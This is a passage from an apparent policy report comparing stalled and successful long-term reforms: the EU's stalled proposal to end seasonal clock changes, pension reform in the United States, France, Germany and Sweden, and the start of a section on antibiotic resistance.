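Congress chooses which laws will expire, so a simple comparison of expiring and permanent laws exaggerates the effect of an expiry date. Members are more likely to set one for a programme they expect to revisit, because the subject changes quickly or because the two sides could agree only on a temporary version. Such subjects would probably return to the agenda without one. A fairer test would compare laws on similar subjects whose expiry dates differ for some unrelated reason, and check whether legislative activity follows the dates.

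The idea fits the results from the American cities, where an existing routine also made change more likely. But routine renewals are easy to extend unchanged, so a place on the agenda doesn't ensure that a reform will be included.

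## The European Union's clock changes

The EU law that makes every member state change its clocks twice a year has no expiry date, so the changes will continue until the European Parliament and the Council agree to end them. In September 2018, the European Commission proposed ending them, and the Council has still not taken a position. Any benefits would arrive within the first year, so a long wait for benefits can't explain why the proposal stalled. The case therefore serves as a control for long-term policies such as pension reform.

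### A popular consultation

Germany and France put their clocks forward in summer during the First World War to save coal used for lighting. Many European countries gave up the practice after the two world wars and returned to it in the 1960s and 1970s. Ten EU countries did so between 1976 and 1981, mostly to match their neighbours, according to the European Commission's *discontinuing seasonal changes of time and repealing Directive 2000/84/EC* (2018). EU law has coordinated the dates since 1980, but governments still choose their own time zones. Seventeen countries use Central European Time, Ireland and Portugal are an hour behind it, and eight eastern countries are an hour ahead.

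In February 2018, after Finland called for a change, the European Parliament voted by 384 to 153 to ask for a review, as Fortune (2018) reported. The Commission held an online consultation from 4 July to 16 August, about half the usual twelve weeks. It received 4.6 million replies, more than any earlier Commission consultation, and 84% of them favoured ending the clock changes.

That figure is a poor guide to how many Europeans wanted the reform, because people who disliked the clock changes had more reason to reply. The European Commission's *Public consultation on EU summertime arrangements* (2018) acknowledges this bias. It also notes that 70% of the replies came from Germany, which had about 16% of the EU's population. The majority for abolition did not depend on the German replies, however, because most respondents wanted abolition in every country except Greece and Cyprus, where small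 majorities preferred the current system, and Malta, which was almost evenly split. In Finland and Poland, 95% of respondents wanted abolition.

The consultation also asked which time people would want all year if the changes ended. 56% of respondents chose summer time and 36% chose winter time, officially called standard time. Summer time was most popular in Portugal (79%), Cyprus (73%) and Poland (72%), and winter time was most popular in Finland (48%), Denmark (46%) and the Netherlands (45%).

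Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, told German television that people wanted permanent summer time, "and so it will be", according to BloombergQuint's *Europe Should Be on Summertime Forever, EU Commission Says* (2018). But the EU does not choose a country's time zone, so the Commission's proposal twelve days later left each government to decide between permanent summer time and permanent winter time.

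### The stall in the Council

The Commission wanted the law to apply from 1 April 2019, less than seven months after proposing it. Every country would put its clocks forward for the last time on 31 March. Countries that preferred winter time could put their clocks back once more in October, but would have to notify the Commission by 27 April.

Few governments had made up their minds. The African Courier reported that Violeta Bulc, the transport commissioner, said seven of the then 28 member states already wanted abolition. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2018), most national delegations had not finished consulting at home. Some wanted to keep changing the clocks, mainly because they saw no convincing evidence that stopping would help. All delegations wanted a coordinated result that avoided "time zone patchworks". Even so, at an informal meeting in Graz in October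 2018, most transport ministers spoke in favour of ending the changes.

Austria, which chaired the Council, offered to postpone the start to April 2021 and to require countries to give 18 months' notice of a time change instead of 6. Delegations generally supported this. In November, Austria proposed that the law should apply only after governments had coordinated their choices and unanimously approved the outcome. This raised legal questions and did not resolve the delegations' concerns, so Austria returned to its earlier text. In December, ministers decided they needed an impact assessment before they could agree.

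On 26 March 2019 Parliament backed the proposal to end seasonal clock changes by 410 votes to 192, with 51 abstentions, according to *Directive discontinuing seasonal changes of time* (2026) in the Legislative Train, Parliament's record of pending laws. Parliament accepted the 2021 start and asked for a coordination group with one representative from each country. Its transport committee had also wanted the Commission to be able to delay a country's choice by a year if that choice threatened the single market. In September 2019 the committee decided to open negotiations, but the Council had no negotiating position, and the Council's work stalled that year.

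In September 2022 the Commission told Parliament that governments were still blocking any change, according to EPRS's *What measures has the European Union taken on seasonal clock changes?* (2023). Poland reopened the issue when it chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, proposing a two-year trial of permanent summer time across the EU. National delegations asked for more analysis, so the Commission ordered a study. Four consultancies started work on it in February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Ongoing study on discontinuing seasonal time changes* (2026). After talks with national officials, they chose ten scenarios that vary which countries adopt which time. They are due to finish by the end of 2026.

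Lithuania takes over the chair in January 2027 and has made ending the clock changes a priority, although as of late October it had not given final approval to this part of its agenda. Its deputy transport minister expects the study's results only in February, expects ministers to discuss the subject that month, and hopes for a vote in late June, according to the Latvian news report *Zināms, kad Eiropā beidzot notiks balsojums par pulksteņa grozīšanas atcelšanu* (nra.lv, 2026).

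The current transport commissioner, Apostolos Tzitzikostas, is also pressing to abolish the clock changes and has raised it with prime ministers. He told Greek journalists in November that Parliament supported him unanimously but that some northern countries preferred to keep changing their clocks, according to vimatisko.gr's *Τέλος στην αλλαγή της ώρας θέλει να βάλει ο A. Τζιτζικώστας* (2026). In 2019, however, 192 members voted against abolition.

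### Evidence on changing the clocks

Changing the clocks has short-term effects, mostly in spring, when people lose an hour of sleep. The Commission's proposal cites a 2016 report for the German parliament, which found that people's body clocks adjust to the spring change less well than researchers had thought. Some people need several weeks. Some studies find that the lost sleep leads to more road accidents in spring, but this effect is hard to separate from other causes. In 2018 the Commission considered the evidence on road safety and on overall health inconclusive.

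Summer time was originally introduced to save energy, but the savings are now small. Italy's grid operator estimated them at about 0.2% of yearly national electricity use, and France's energy agency estimated about 0.1%. More efficient lighting reduces them further.

These estimates compare summer months on summer time with the same months on winter time, so they bear more on which time to keep than on whether to stop changing the clocks. A country that adopted permanent summer time should keep the saving, because its clocks in summer would be the same as they are now. A country would lose the saving only under permanent winter time. The estimates don't cover how permanent summer time would affect energy use in winter.

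### Evidence on which time to keep

Summer time moves an hour of daylight from morning to evening compared with standard time. The table gives approximate sunrise times in three capitals.

| City | 21 December, winter time | 21 December, summer time | 21 June, winter time | 21 June, summer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 8:35 | 9:35 | 5:45 | 6:45 |
| Warsaw | 7:45 | 8:45 | 3:15 | 4:15 |
| Helsinki | 9:25 | 10:25 | 2:55 | 3:55 |

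Poland's preference for permanent summer time is easy to understand. The midwinter sun would rise in Warsaw at about the time it now rises in Madrid, whereas permanent winter time would bring sunrise in Warsaw at 3:15 a.m. in June.

Euronews' *Winter or summer time* (2026) reports that health experts tend to favour winter time. Morning light helps keep the body clock in step with the day, and permanent summer time would give people less of it before work or school in winter. Many people care more about light evenings. In the consultation, evening leisure was the main reason supporters of the current system gave for keeping it. Health experts and these members of the public may therefore agree on ending the clock changes but disagree about which time to keep.

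Neither time is clearly better for road safety. During the consultation, Ireland's Road Safety Authority submitted a report on a plan to move the country's clocks forward by an hour. The report reached no firm conclusion, because lighter evenings would mean darker mornings and the total number of accidents might be about the same.

Some countries have tried permanent summer time and abandoned it. Russia adopted it in 2011 and switched to permanent winter time in 2014 after it proved unpopular. The UK and Ireland stayed an hour ahead all year from 1968 and returned to changing their clocks in 1972. These cases are few, but they suggest that people can like the idea of permanent summer time and still dislike the dark winter mornings it brings. The Commission ran its consultation in July and August, when late sunsets were most attractive.

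### How a free choice creates new borders

Germany and the Netherlands currently keep the same time, while Portugal is an hour behind Spain. These differences stay the same all year because every EU country changes its clocks on the same night.

If the clock changes ended, every country would have to choose one of its two present times, and each choice would affect the difference with its neighbours:

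- If Germany chose summer time and the Netherlands winter time, there would be an hour's difference at a border that has none today.
- If Poland chose summer time and Lithuania winter time, their present one-hour difference would disappear.
- If Sweden chose winter time and Finland summer time, the difference between them would grow from one hour to two.

The 17 countries on Central European Time could combine their choices in 131,072 ways, only two of which would keep them all on the same time. Governments would consult each other, so most of these combinations are very unlikely. But a country with many neighbours still has reason to worry about a mismatch. Germany borders eight EU countries, all of which share its time. If each had an independent 90% chance of making the same choice as Germany, there would be only a 43% chance that all eight did.

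Neighbours outside the EU add to the problem. If Ireland stopped changing its clocks and the UK kept changing its own, Ireland and Northern Ireland would be an hour apart for half of every year.

The Commission's 2018 proposal calls the evidence conclusive on only one point, that uncoordinated time changes would harm the single market by raising the cost of cross-border trade, disrupting transport and lowering productivity. A government could therefore dislike changing the clocks but dislike uncoordinated time even more, and decline to support abolition until it knew what its neighbours would do. Likewise, in the earlier two-country example, moving first made sense only if the other country was likely to follow.

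EU law requires every member state to keep changing its clocks, so no country can be the first to stop. A government can announce which time it would choose, but it cannot show that it is serious by acting first. No such law existed in the 1970s, when countries adopted summer time one after another, following their neighbours. This is what one would expect if matching clocks mattered more to them than the exact time.

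In 2018, most governments wanted to avoid a patchwork of time zones by agreeing on each country's time before they voted. But each government decides its own time zone, so such an agreement needs all of them. Austria wrote this requirement into the text, which gave every government a veto over a law that a qualified majority could otherwise pass. Scharpf found a similar problem in farm policy. In both cases, governments wanted a common result without giving up control over their own decisions.

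Poland's trial would have avoided new time differences between EU countries, because they would all have moved to permanent summer time together. Delegations still asked for more analysis, so fear of such differences can't fully explain the delay. Some governments apparently dislike permanent summer time or prefer the present system. Lithuania's deputy minister said that southern countries tend to favour summer time for its light evenings, while Nordic countries worry about dark winter mornings. Lithuania wants to end the changes whichever time others choose. That avoids a dispute over which time to share, but if countries then choose separately, neighbours could again end up on different times.

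### Asking for more study

The 2018 request for an impact assessment was reasonable. The Commission had reports from 1999 to 2017, but they mostly covered the existing summer time or a system in which countries switched separately. It left each government to work out how permanent summer or winter time would affect its country. Governments had less than seven months to do this, agree with their neighbours and change their laws. Airlines and other businesses also needed time to adjust schedules and software.

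The seven-year delay that followed is harder to defend. Ministers said in December 2018 that they needed an assessment, but the current study did not begin until February 2026. The Council could have pressed the Commission for one at any time, and the Commission, which listed the proposal as a priority in January 2020, could have started one itself. The pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis probably explain some of the delay, since ministers had more urgent work. Still, governments that wanted to decide would have had reason to press for the evidence.

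A study also can't settle the whole dispute, because it can't determine how much a light evening in July is worth compared with a dark morning in January. It can estimate what a patchwork would cost, and if the cost proved small, governments would have less reason to wait for their neighbours. The trial would have given them direct evidence about permanent summer time, including how people felt after two winters of it. But it would have tested only one of the two options, and countries would have had to pay to adjust their systems, perhaps twice.

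Asking for a study would be diligence rather than delay if the study had a deadline, the decision had a date, and governments said beforehand what result would change their vote. The 2018 request led to none of these for years. The present study has a deadline, although it seems to be slipping, and Lithuania wants a vote soon afterwards. In June 2026, however, the Commission was still asking governments which effects mattered most to them.

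### What is left without a distant payoff

Industry opposition was also weak, since no industry stood to lose heavily from abolition. Aviation groups asked for harmonised rules and enough notice but did not campaign against the reform. Coordination failure is a better explanation, because most of the ministers in Graz disliked the clock changes but could not agree on a replacement. It is only a partial one, since a few governments preferred to keep the changes.

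Low salience probably kept the proposal from returning to the agenda. Politicians tend to raise it in the days before a clock change. Two days before the March 2021 change, members of the transport committee urged the Council to act. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called for an end to the system in the week before the October 2025 change (Hernández-Morales, 2025, *Spain restarts push to kill daylight saving time in EU*). The Irish MEP Seán Kelly did the same two days before the October 2026 change (Finnerty, 2026, *EU needs to take action on clock changes, says Fine Gael MEP*). Each person gains little from the reform and each government loses little by delaying it another six months, so modest doubts are enough to stop it.

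The control has limits for the same reason. It shows that a reform can stall without a distant payoff, but it doesn't rule out that a distant payoff makes reform harder. A pension reform requires much larger sacrifices, and the delay in its benefits may well add to the obstacles that stopped the clock reform.

The Council has not voted on the proposal, so nobody knows whether a qualified majority exists. The support in Graz came from ministers speaking informally, when most delegations had no final position. A vote in June 2027 would show which governments are opposed and which were only undecided. If that vote does not happen, responsibility for the proposal passes in July to Greece, where consultation respondents were most in favour of keeping the clock changes.

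## Pension reform in the United States, France, Germany and Sweden

Pension reform makes people pay more, work longer or live on less now so that the scheme can still pay pensions decades later, whereas ending the clock changes would burden each person little and bring benefits within a year. Pension forecasts are better than those for most long-term policies, because most of the people who will draw a pension in 2050 are already working. Even so, the US Congress has not closed a growing gap in pension funding, France has suspended a reform it had enacted, and Germany's cabinet has just postponed a decision. The United States did enact a reform in 1983, as did Sweden in the 1990s.

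### How a pay-as-you-go pension balances

In a pay-as-you-go scheme, this year's workers pay this year's pensions. If $L$ workers earn an average wage $w$ and pay a share $c$ of it, the scheme collects $cwL$. If $P$ pensioners receive an average pension $b$, it spends $bP$. The two sums are equal when

$$c=\frac{P}{L}\times\frac{b}{w}$$

The contribution rate needed to pay for pensions equals the number of pensioners per worker times the average pension as a share of the average wage. In the United States there were about 2.6 workers for each person drawing a public pension in 2025, and the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) projects 1.9 by 2075. If the average pension is 40% of the average taxed wage, which is close to the American figure, contributions must be 15.4% of wages with 2.6 workers per pensioner and 21.1% with 1.9.

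A country whose ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.9 can respond in several ways:

- It can keep the pension at 40% of the wage and raise contributions to 21.1%.
- It can keep contributions at 15.4% and let the pension fall to 29% of the wage.
- It can keep both and raise the pension age until there are 2.6 workers per pensioner again. About 19 of every 100 pensioners would have to work instead. If people draw a pension for 20 years on average, that means retiring almost four years later.

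The first option hurts workers, the second hurts pensioners, and the third hurts people near retirement who can't easily keep working. A reserve fund or government borrowing can postpone the choice.

### A fund that runs out in 2032

Social Security, the US public pension, takes 12.4% of wages up to $184,500 a year, split between employer and worker. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* projects that in 2026 the scheme's income, not counting interest, will be 12.91% of taxable wages and its costs 15.37%. Reserves that the scheme built up between 1983 and 2009 cover the difference.

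Those reserves are shrinking, and the trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032. Social Security can't legally spend more than it has, so pensions would then automatically fall to 78% of scheduled benefits, according to *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. Congress could delay and reduce the cut by letting the retirement fund draw on the separate disability fund. Together, the two funds would last until the third quarter of 2034 and then pay 83% of benefits, falling to 65% by 2100.

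Over the next 75 years, the projected average gap between Social Security's income and costs is 4.42% of taxable wages, up from 3.82% in the 2025 report. This gap includes the cost of ending the period with a year's worth of reserves. The table shows what it would take to pay benefits until 2100 without that final reserve, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026) and CRFB.

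| Measure, if Congress used only this one | Starting in 2026 | Starting in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the 12.4% payroll tax | 4.25 points | 4.90 points |
| Cut for all beneficiaries | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| Cut for new beneficiaries only | 30% | not enough even at 100% |

Eight years of delay add 0.65 percentage points to the tax rise, or about 0.08 points per year. For someone earning $60,000, each year of delay adds roughly $49 a year to the eventual tax, counting the employer's share, which is too little to make any single year's delay look reckless.

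The gap grew much faster than that last year, but mostly for reasons other than delay. Of the 0.60-point increase, only 0.07 came from moving the 75-year window forward by a year. Lower expected birth rates added 0.35 points and lower expected immigration 0.21. Congress added 0.16 with the 2025 tax law, which cut the income tax pensioners pay on their benefits and so reduced the funds' revenue. Faster expected wage growth and other revisions offset some of this.

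Delay also removes options (see the last row of the table). Cutting only new pensions protects everyone who has already retired, but it saves money slowly. If one beneficiary in 20 is new, cancelling all new pensions would save 5% in the first year, but the shortfall in 2034 would be 17%. Removing the cap on taxed wages would once have closed the whole gap, but would now close about half.

Republicans and Democrats both say they want to prevent the automatic cut, but they disagree about who should pay, so the dispute is probably a war of attrition. Until 2032, neither side's voters lose anything by waiting. But senators elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, so they are likely to be in office when the retirement fund runs out.

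### The deal of 1983

The fund has not been closer to empty since 1983. By then it had borrowed from the disability and hospital insurance funds, and without new money it could not have paid full benefits on time from July. President Reagan had set up a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan in December 1981. The White House and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose its members, several of whom sat in Congress. In January 1983, after Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, had accepted the terms, the commission endorsed a package by 12 votes to 3. Reagan signed the law in April.

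Both sides accepted things they disliked. Pensioners received their yearly cost-of-living increase six months late, and better-off pensioners began to pay income tax on up to half of their benefits. Some scheduled tax rises on workers and employers took effect early. These measures brought in money at once, but they closed only about two-thirds of the long-term gap. To close the rest, the commission's Republican appointees wanted a higher pension age and its Democratic appointees wanted a tax rise in 2010. The House chose the higher age by 228 votes to 202.

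The age for a full pension rose from 65 to 67, starting with people who turned 62 in 2000 and ending with those who did so in 2022. Nobody over 45 in 1983 lost anything by it. The deadline does not explain this change, which saved nothing for 17 years. Congress could have passed only the measures that produced cash for July, but it used a bill that had to pass to address the long-term problem too.

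The reformers meant the law to secure the scheme for 75 years. They assumed real wages would grow by 1.5% a year, but growth has averaged about 0.9% over the past 20 years, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. Wage inequality also rose, so a larger share of earnings was exempt from the tax. If the combined funds last until 2034, the deal will have held for 51 years, a long time for a compromise that two parties reached in a few months.

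A similar rescue would be harder in 2032. The long-term gap in 1983 was about 1.8% of taxable wages, less than half the present gap. The commission could cover the immediate shortfall with modest measures and apply the unpopular one to people decades from retirement. A deal at the 2032 deadline would need large, immediate tax rises or benefit cuts, because gradual changes would not bring in enough money in time. In 2026, the trustees advised Congress to act early and phase changes in.

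### France's suspended law

French pensions have no reserve fund whose exhaustion would cut payments automatically. The pension deficit adds to public debt, so legislators can delay reform without a visible deadline. The Comité de suivi des retraites, a committee of five experts required by law to monitor the system, publishes an opinion each year. Its *Avis 2026* (2026) puts the deficit at 0.2% of GDP in 2025, 1.2% in 2050 and 2.4% in 2070.

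In 2023 the French government raised the minimum pension age from 62 to 64, by three months for each year of birth. The first people to wait longer were already 61 when the law passed. The Senate voted for the law, but the government didn't expect to win the final vote in the National Assembly. It used Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless the Assembly brings down the government. A motion to do so failed by nine votes. The Assembly is therefore a special case among legislatures that have enacted and then suspended reforms, because a majority of its members never voted for this one.

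After the 2024 election no party or alliance had a majority, and a government could offer changes to the law in exchange for support. In October 2025 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu offered to halt the increases until January 2028, after the next presidential election. The Connexion's *French prime minister suspends pension reform in bid for budget backing* reports that the Socialists agreed in return not to file a no-confidence motion. Other parties filed two, and the stronger got 271 of the 289 votes needed to bring down the government.

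On 12 November the Assembly approved the suspension by 255 votes to 146, with 104 abstentions. The supporters included Socialists, Greens and Marine Le Pen's National Rally, according to JURIST's *France votes to suspend pension reform law*. The suspension would have passed by five votes even if everyone who abstained had voted against it. Some opponents were left-wing members who wanted to repeal the reform altogether.

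France's suspension of its pension reform changes the reform little as long as the increases in the retirement age resume on schedule. According to Service Public's *Suspension of pension reform* (2026), a government information page, people born in 1968 can now retire at 63 years and 9 months instead of 64, and the age of 64 applies to those born in 1969 or later. Most of those affected can retire three months earlier.

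The labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, put the cost of the suspension at €300 million in 2026 and €1.9 billion in 2027. The monitoring committee expects it to cost nearly €2 billion in 2030 and to add €13 billion of debt by 2033, about 0.4% of one year's GDP. The same law restricted drawing a pension while working, which should save about as much in 2030 as the suspension costs.

The head of the main state pension fund expects nearly 70,000 more people to retire in 2026 because of the change, according to RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026), which puts the extra cost at €3.3 billion. That sum presumably covers several years, because annual pensions of €20,000 for 70,000 people would cost €1.4 billion in a full year, and the new ages applied only from September.

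A permanent halt would cost far more than a pause. The monitoring committee already assumes in its deficit forecasts that the increases will resume in 2028. The next president could prevent that, and the parties are campaigning on the issue. Bruno Retailleau, the centre-right Republicans' candidate, wants the reform restored, as Barbarit (2026) reports in *Budget*.

In November 2026 the French Senate voted to restore it in the social security budget for 2027. Yehaiten (2026), in *Retraite à 64 ans*, calls the vote largely symbolic, because the government opposes it and the Assembly is unlikely to agree. A committee of deputies and senators then failed to agree on the budget, and the bill went back to the Assembly (Jacquot, 2026, *Budget 2027 de la Sécurité sociale*).

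Parliament has also avoided a smaller and quicker remedy. The monitoring committee recommended that pensions rise by a total of about two percentage points less than inflation by 2030. A pension of €1,500 a month would then be about €30 lower than if it had kept up with inflation. The change would balance the system in 2030, although not for long. The government proposed a version for 2026, and Parliament rejected it. *Niveau des retraites en 2027* (Jacquot, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the labour minister said the text would raise all pensions in line with inflation if the prime minister used Article 49.3 for the 2027 budget.

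### Germany's commission and the bill that followed

Germany has already passed one pension reform with a long phase-in. In 2007 a coalition of the two largest parties, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, voted to raise the normal pension age from 65 to 67 between 2012 and 2031. That schedule is still in force. In 2014 the same parties, again in coalition, let people with 45 years of contributions retire earlier without a deduction, at first at 63. Both supporters and opponents still call this exception the "pension at 63", although its minimum age is rising to 65.

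Germany also has an automatic rule. In 2004, on the advice of an earlier commission, it added a "sustainability factor" to the pension formula, which slows pension growth when the number of pensioners per contributor rises. Later governments guaranteed a minimum pension level, and the factor will have no effect until 2032. The labour ministry expects that by 2050, without further reform, contributions will rise from 18.6% to more than 21% of wages and the standard pension will fall to 46.1% of the average wage (BMAS fact sheet, *Stabilität und Gerechtigkeit in der Rente auch in Zukunft*, 2026).

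The German government asked a commission to plan for the years after 2031. In June 2026 the commission delivered 33 recommendations. Welfare associations, the opposition and some Social Democrats objected, according to ntv's *Nach der Kommissionsarbeit folgt der politische Kampf um die Rente* (2026). The labour minister, the Social Democrat Alexander Schweitzer, published a bill in November. The table draws on the ministry's fact sheet and *Rentenreform 2026* (2026), an article in the Social Democrats' newspaper, vorwärts.

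| Subject | Commission | Ministry's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pension age | raise it moderately | link it to life expectancy, probably 67.5 in 2042 and 70 in 2092 |
| Full pension after 45 years | abolish it | keep it, but stop counting periods such as unemployment from 2029 |
| Early pension after 35 years | raise the age from 63 to 64 | the same from 2032, with larger deductions from July 2028 |
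| Low-paid "minijobs" | include them in the scheme | include them from 2028, with a few exceptions |
| Pension savings invested in a public fund | introduce it | promise it now and leave the details to a second law in 2027 |

The ministry added the larger deductions itself. People who retire early lose 0.3% of their pension for each month they retire early, and the bill would raise this to 0.4%. Someone who retired three years early would lose 14.4% instead of 10.8%. Keeping the pension after 45 years was the bigger departure, because the coalition had argued about it since June.

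The German cabinet planned to approve the bill on 16 December. On 8 December government sources said the cabinet would wait until 2027 and approve the whole package together, including the full rules for the invested pension, which they still promise to launch on 1 January 2028. The Berlin Eye's *Germany delays pension reform to 2027, pushing back Merz's timetable* (2026) reports that Thorsten Frei, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, would rather have a better result after Christmas than a poor one before it. Most of the resistance came from Chancellor Friedrich Merz's own Christian Democrats, according to *Friedrich Merz* (2026), a report on news.de.

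Parliament has not received the bill, so the reform has not yet stalled. A few more months of work on an invested pension may also be sensible, since the ministry notes that Sweden took more than six years to prepare its own. But more time won't settle the dispute over the 45-year rule, which is not technical.

### Sweden's agreement and its automatic brake

Sweden began its reform in 1991 with a working group of politicians from all seven parties in parliament. By 1994 five of them, the Social Democrats and four parties to their right, had agreed on the principles. Together the five held 308 of the 349 seats. Parliament passed the detailed laws in 1998, and the first pensions under the new rules were paid in 2001.

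Sweden's new system fixes contributions at 18.5% of pensionable income. Of this, 2.5 points go into investment funds that each person can choose. The other 16 points pay current pensions, but the state also records them in an account in the worker's name, and the balance grows with average incomes. When the worker retires, the pension agency divides the balance by a number based on life expectancy at that age. A balance of 3.2 million kronor divided by 16 gives 200,000 a year. If people live longer and the number rises to 17, the pension falls to about 188,000, unless the person works longer.

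Sweden fixed the contribution rate, $c$ in the formula above, and let the ratio of the average pension to the average wage, $b/w$, adjust. At a contribution rate of 16%, the average pension would be about 42% of the average wage with 2.6 workers per pensioner and 30% with 1.9. Future pensioners bear the risk of there being fewer workers per pensioner, and no later parliament has to vote for a cut.

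In 2001 the same parties added an automatic balancing rule. Each year the pension agency compares what the system owes with its assets, which are its reserve fund plus the estimated value of future contributions. Normally pensions rise by 1.6 percentage points less than incomes. If the assets cover only 97% of what the system owes, the agency multiplies the income index that pensions follow by 0.97. With incomes growing by 3%, pensions would then fall by about 1.7% instead of rising by 1.4%. Once the system recovers, pensions rise faster until they have caught up.

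The 2008 financial crisis triggered Sweden's automatic pension brake. Pensions fell by 3.0% in 2010 and 4.3% in 2011, without a vote on either amount. However, in 2009 politicians softened the rule by averaging the value of the reserve fund over three years, and the government cut pensioners' income tax. In 2021 parliament added a supplement for people with low and moderate pensions. The brake worked because the parties that had agreed to it left the main rule alone and paid for relief from the ordinary budget.

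The German factor has the same purpose, but a guarantee made it ineffective when it would have begun to hurt pensioners. An automatic rule therefore leaves pensions subject to politics, but opponents of a cut, rather than its supporters, must assemble a majority.

### The case against raising the pension age

Many opponents of these reforms accept the arithmetic but object to how the burden is shared. If France required 43 years of contributions and had no minimum age, someone who started work at 18 could retire at 61, and a graduate who started at 24 could retire at 67. A minimum age of 64 would make the first person work 46 years and would not affect the second. French law lets people who started young retire earlier than others, which narrows this gap but does not always close it.

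Manual workers also tend to die younger. If a labourer expects to live to 80 and a manager to 86, raising the pension age from 62 to 64 shortens the labourer's retirement by 11% and the manager's by 8%. Some labourers can't work until 64, and they may claim unemployment or sickness benefits instead of a pension, which reduces the saving from the reform.

Pierre Moscovici, a former head of France's national audit office, thinks pension reform is essential but opposed the 2023 reform. Yehaiten reports that he prefers gradually raising the number of years people must contribute, as a 2014 reform did, with allowances for arduous jobs. He also said that the 2023 reform "wasn't working", or it would not have been suspended. This argument is weak, since the government suspended the reform to survive. The 70,000 additional retirements expected in 2026 suggest that the higher retirement age had been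 keeping people at work.

Years worked are also an imperfect measure of hardship. Under the German rule, an office worker who started at 18 and never lost a job can retire early on a full pension, but a roofer who started at the same age and has to stop at 58 because of a bad back has only 40 years and doesn't qualify. Abolishing the rule, as the commission proposes, therefore need not be unfair to manual workers, provided that people in poor health have another way to retire early.

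Other opponents would raise revenue instead. In the United States, they can point out that wage inequality helped to cause the gap by moving earnings above the tax cap. Taxing those earnings would address that cause but still leave about half of the gap. In France, the monitoring committee expects pension spending to stay at about 14% of GDP until 2045. The growing deficit of the next two decades therefore comes from falling revenue, and opponents can reasonably ask why pensioners should pay for it.

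The committee replies that the main scheme for private-sector workers has a deficit that doesn't appear in the national totals and would grow to 0.9% of GDP by 2045. It adds that French contributions are already among the highest in the rich world. It also cites simulations by several teams of economists in which only later retirement helped growth, jobs and public finances, while higher contributions and lower pensions harmed the economy. But the decree that defines the committee's work forbids it to propose contributions above 28%, a limit that contributions have already reached. Because the committee works within this political limit, its advice can't show that experts free to choose would reject a tax rise.

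Past forecasts also give opponents some reason for doubt. Experts expected German contributions to rise after 2007, but they fell from 19.9% to 18.6%. More women took jobs and more workers immigrated, so Germans who waited were right for almost two decades. The ministry thinks neither women's employment nor immigration can close the gap again. American forecasters were too optimistic about wages and may be too optimistic about births. The trustees assume the birth rate will rise from about 1.59 children per woman to 1.75 by 2045.

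### Deadlines, ownership and phase-ins

The table sets the two lasting reforms beside the three unsettled cases.

| Case | Pressure to act | Parties committed to the plan | First people to face a later age or new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1983 | benefits late within months | both | those who turned 62 in 2000 |
| Sweden, 1994–1998 | recession and long-term forecasts | five, with 88% of seats | those born in 1938, with most of the old formula kept |
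| France, 2023 | a growing deficit, no fixed date | a government without an Assembly majority | those aged 61, within months |
| Germany, 2026 | rising contributions after 2031 | governing parties still divided | planned for 2029 |
| United States, 2026 | automatic cut in 2032 | no agreed plan | none |

The clearest difference between the reforms that lasted and the others is that rival parties had supported the lasting ones. In Sweden, any likely government after 1994 would include a party that had signed the agreement, so parties had little to gain by promising to undo it. Andersson and Lindvall's model predicts this effect of shared power. In France, every opposition party could campaign against the law without attacking its own record. In Germany, both main parties had voted for the pension age of 67, and they later amended it but did not repeal it.

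A deadline seems to help but is not essential. Sweden had a deep recession in the early 1990s and poor forecasts, but it reformed its pensions without being about to miss a payment. The American deadline of 1983 worked partly because it was a few months away. Congress has known about the 2032 deadline for years, and so far it has responded by reducing the funds' income.

The French law was also phased in, but too quickly for the phase-in to protect it. The 1983 US law gave people 17 years' notice of a higher retirement age, and in Sweden only those born in 1954 or later came entirely under the new formula. Slow phase-ins reduce opposition because the people who lose out are young and far from retirement. They also save less in the early years, so a government that has waited until the money is nearly gone can't afford one.

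These cases are too few to separate the causes. Parties may find it easier to agree on a milder reform, in which case the mildness explains both why they agreed and why the reform lasted. Sweden also has a tradition of settling large reforms between parties, which another country would not acquire by copying its working group.

Commissions had mixed results. The 1983 US commission included members who could speak for their parties in Congress, and party leaders had settled the terms before it voted. Sweden's working group consisted of the politicians who would later vote on the law. France's monitoring committee consists of experts, and Parliament rejected its main recommendation for 2026. The German commission produced a detailed plan before the governing parties had agreed on its most contested point, and the parties resumed their argument after reading it.

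In 2010 President Obama's commission on the federal debt, which included members of Congress from both parties, failed to agree on a plan that included a higher pension age and a higher cap on taxed wages. Its rules required 14 of its 18 members to support the plan, and only 11 did. Social Security was not close to missing a payment at the time, and its trustees expected the combined funds to last until 2037.

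## Antibiotic resistance: limits on use and payment for new drugs

Workers who pay higher pension contributions can expect a pension in return, but a patient who goes without an antibiotic, or a farmer who stops adding one to feed, mostly protects strangers, many of whom live abroad or aren't yet born. Governments have tried to slow antibiotic resistance by limiting how people use existing drugs and by paying companies to develop new ones.

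### A resource that use destroys

An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria. Bacteria that survive, thanks to a mutation or genes picked up from other bacteria, multiply and spread, so each use makes the drug slightly less likely to work for the next person.

Suppose a course of antibiotics gives a patient 10 units of benefit and causes 15 units of future harm through resistance, spread over a million people. The patient bears almost none of that harm, so taking the drug looks sensible, although everyone together loses 5 units. The shared fishery described earlier has the same problem, but a fishery often recovers when fishing stops, whereas resistance may decline only slowly when antibiotic use falls.

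Stricter limits on antibiotic use keep old drugs working for longer, but they also reduce sales of new ones, so companies have less reason to develop them.

### How many people die

Estimates of the death toll from resistance can differ several-fold because they count different things. Health Policy Watch, a news outlet, cites an estimate from the EU's medicines agency of more than 35,000 deaths a year in Europe and over a million worldwide. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a parliamentary report, reports that resistance contributes to 35,200 deaths a year in the UK. If both figures measured the same thing, people in the UK would be more than six times as likely to die of resistance as people in the EU.

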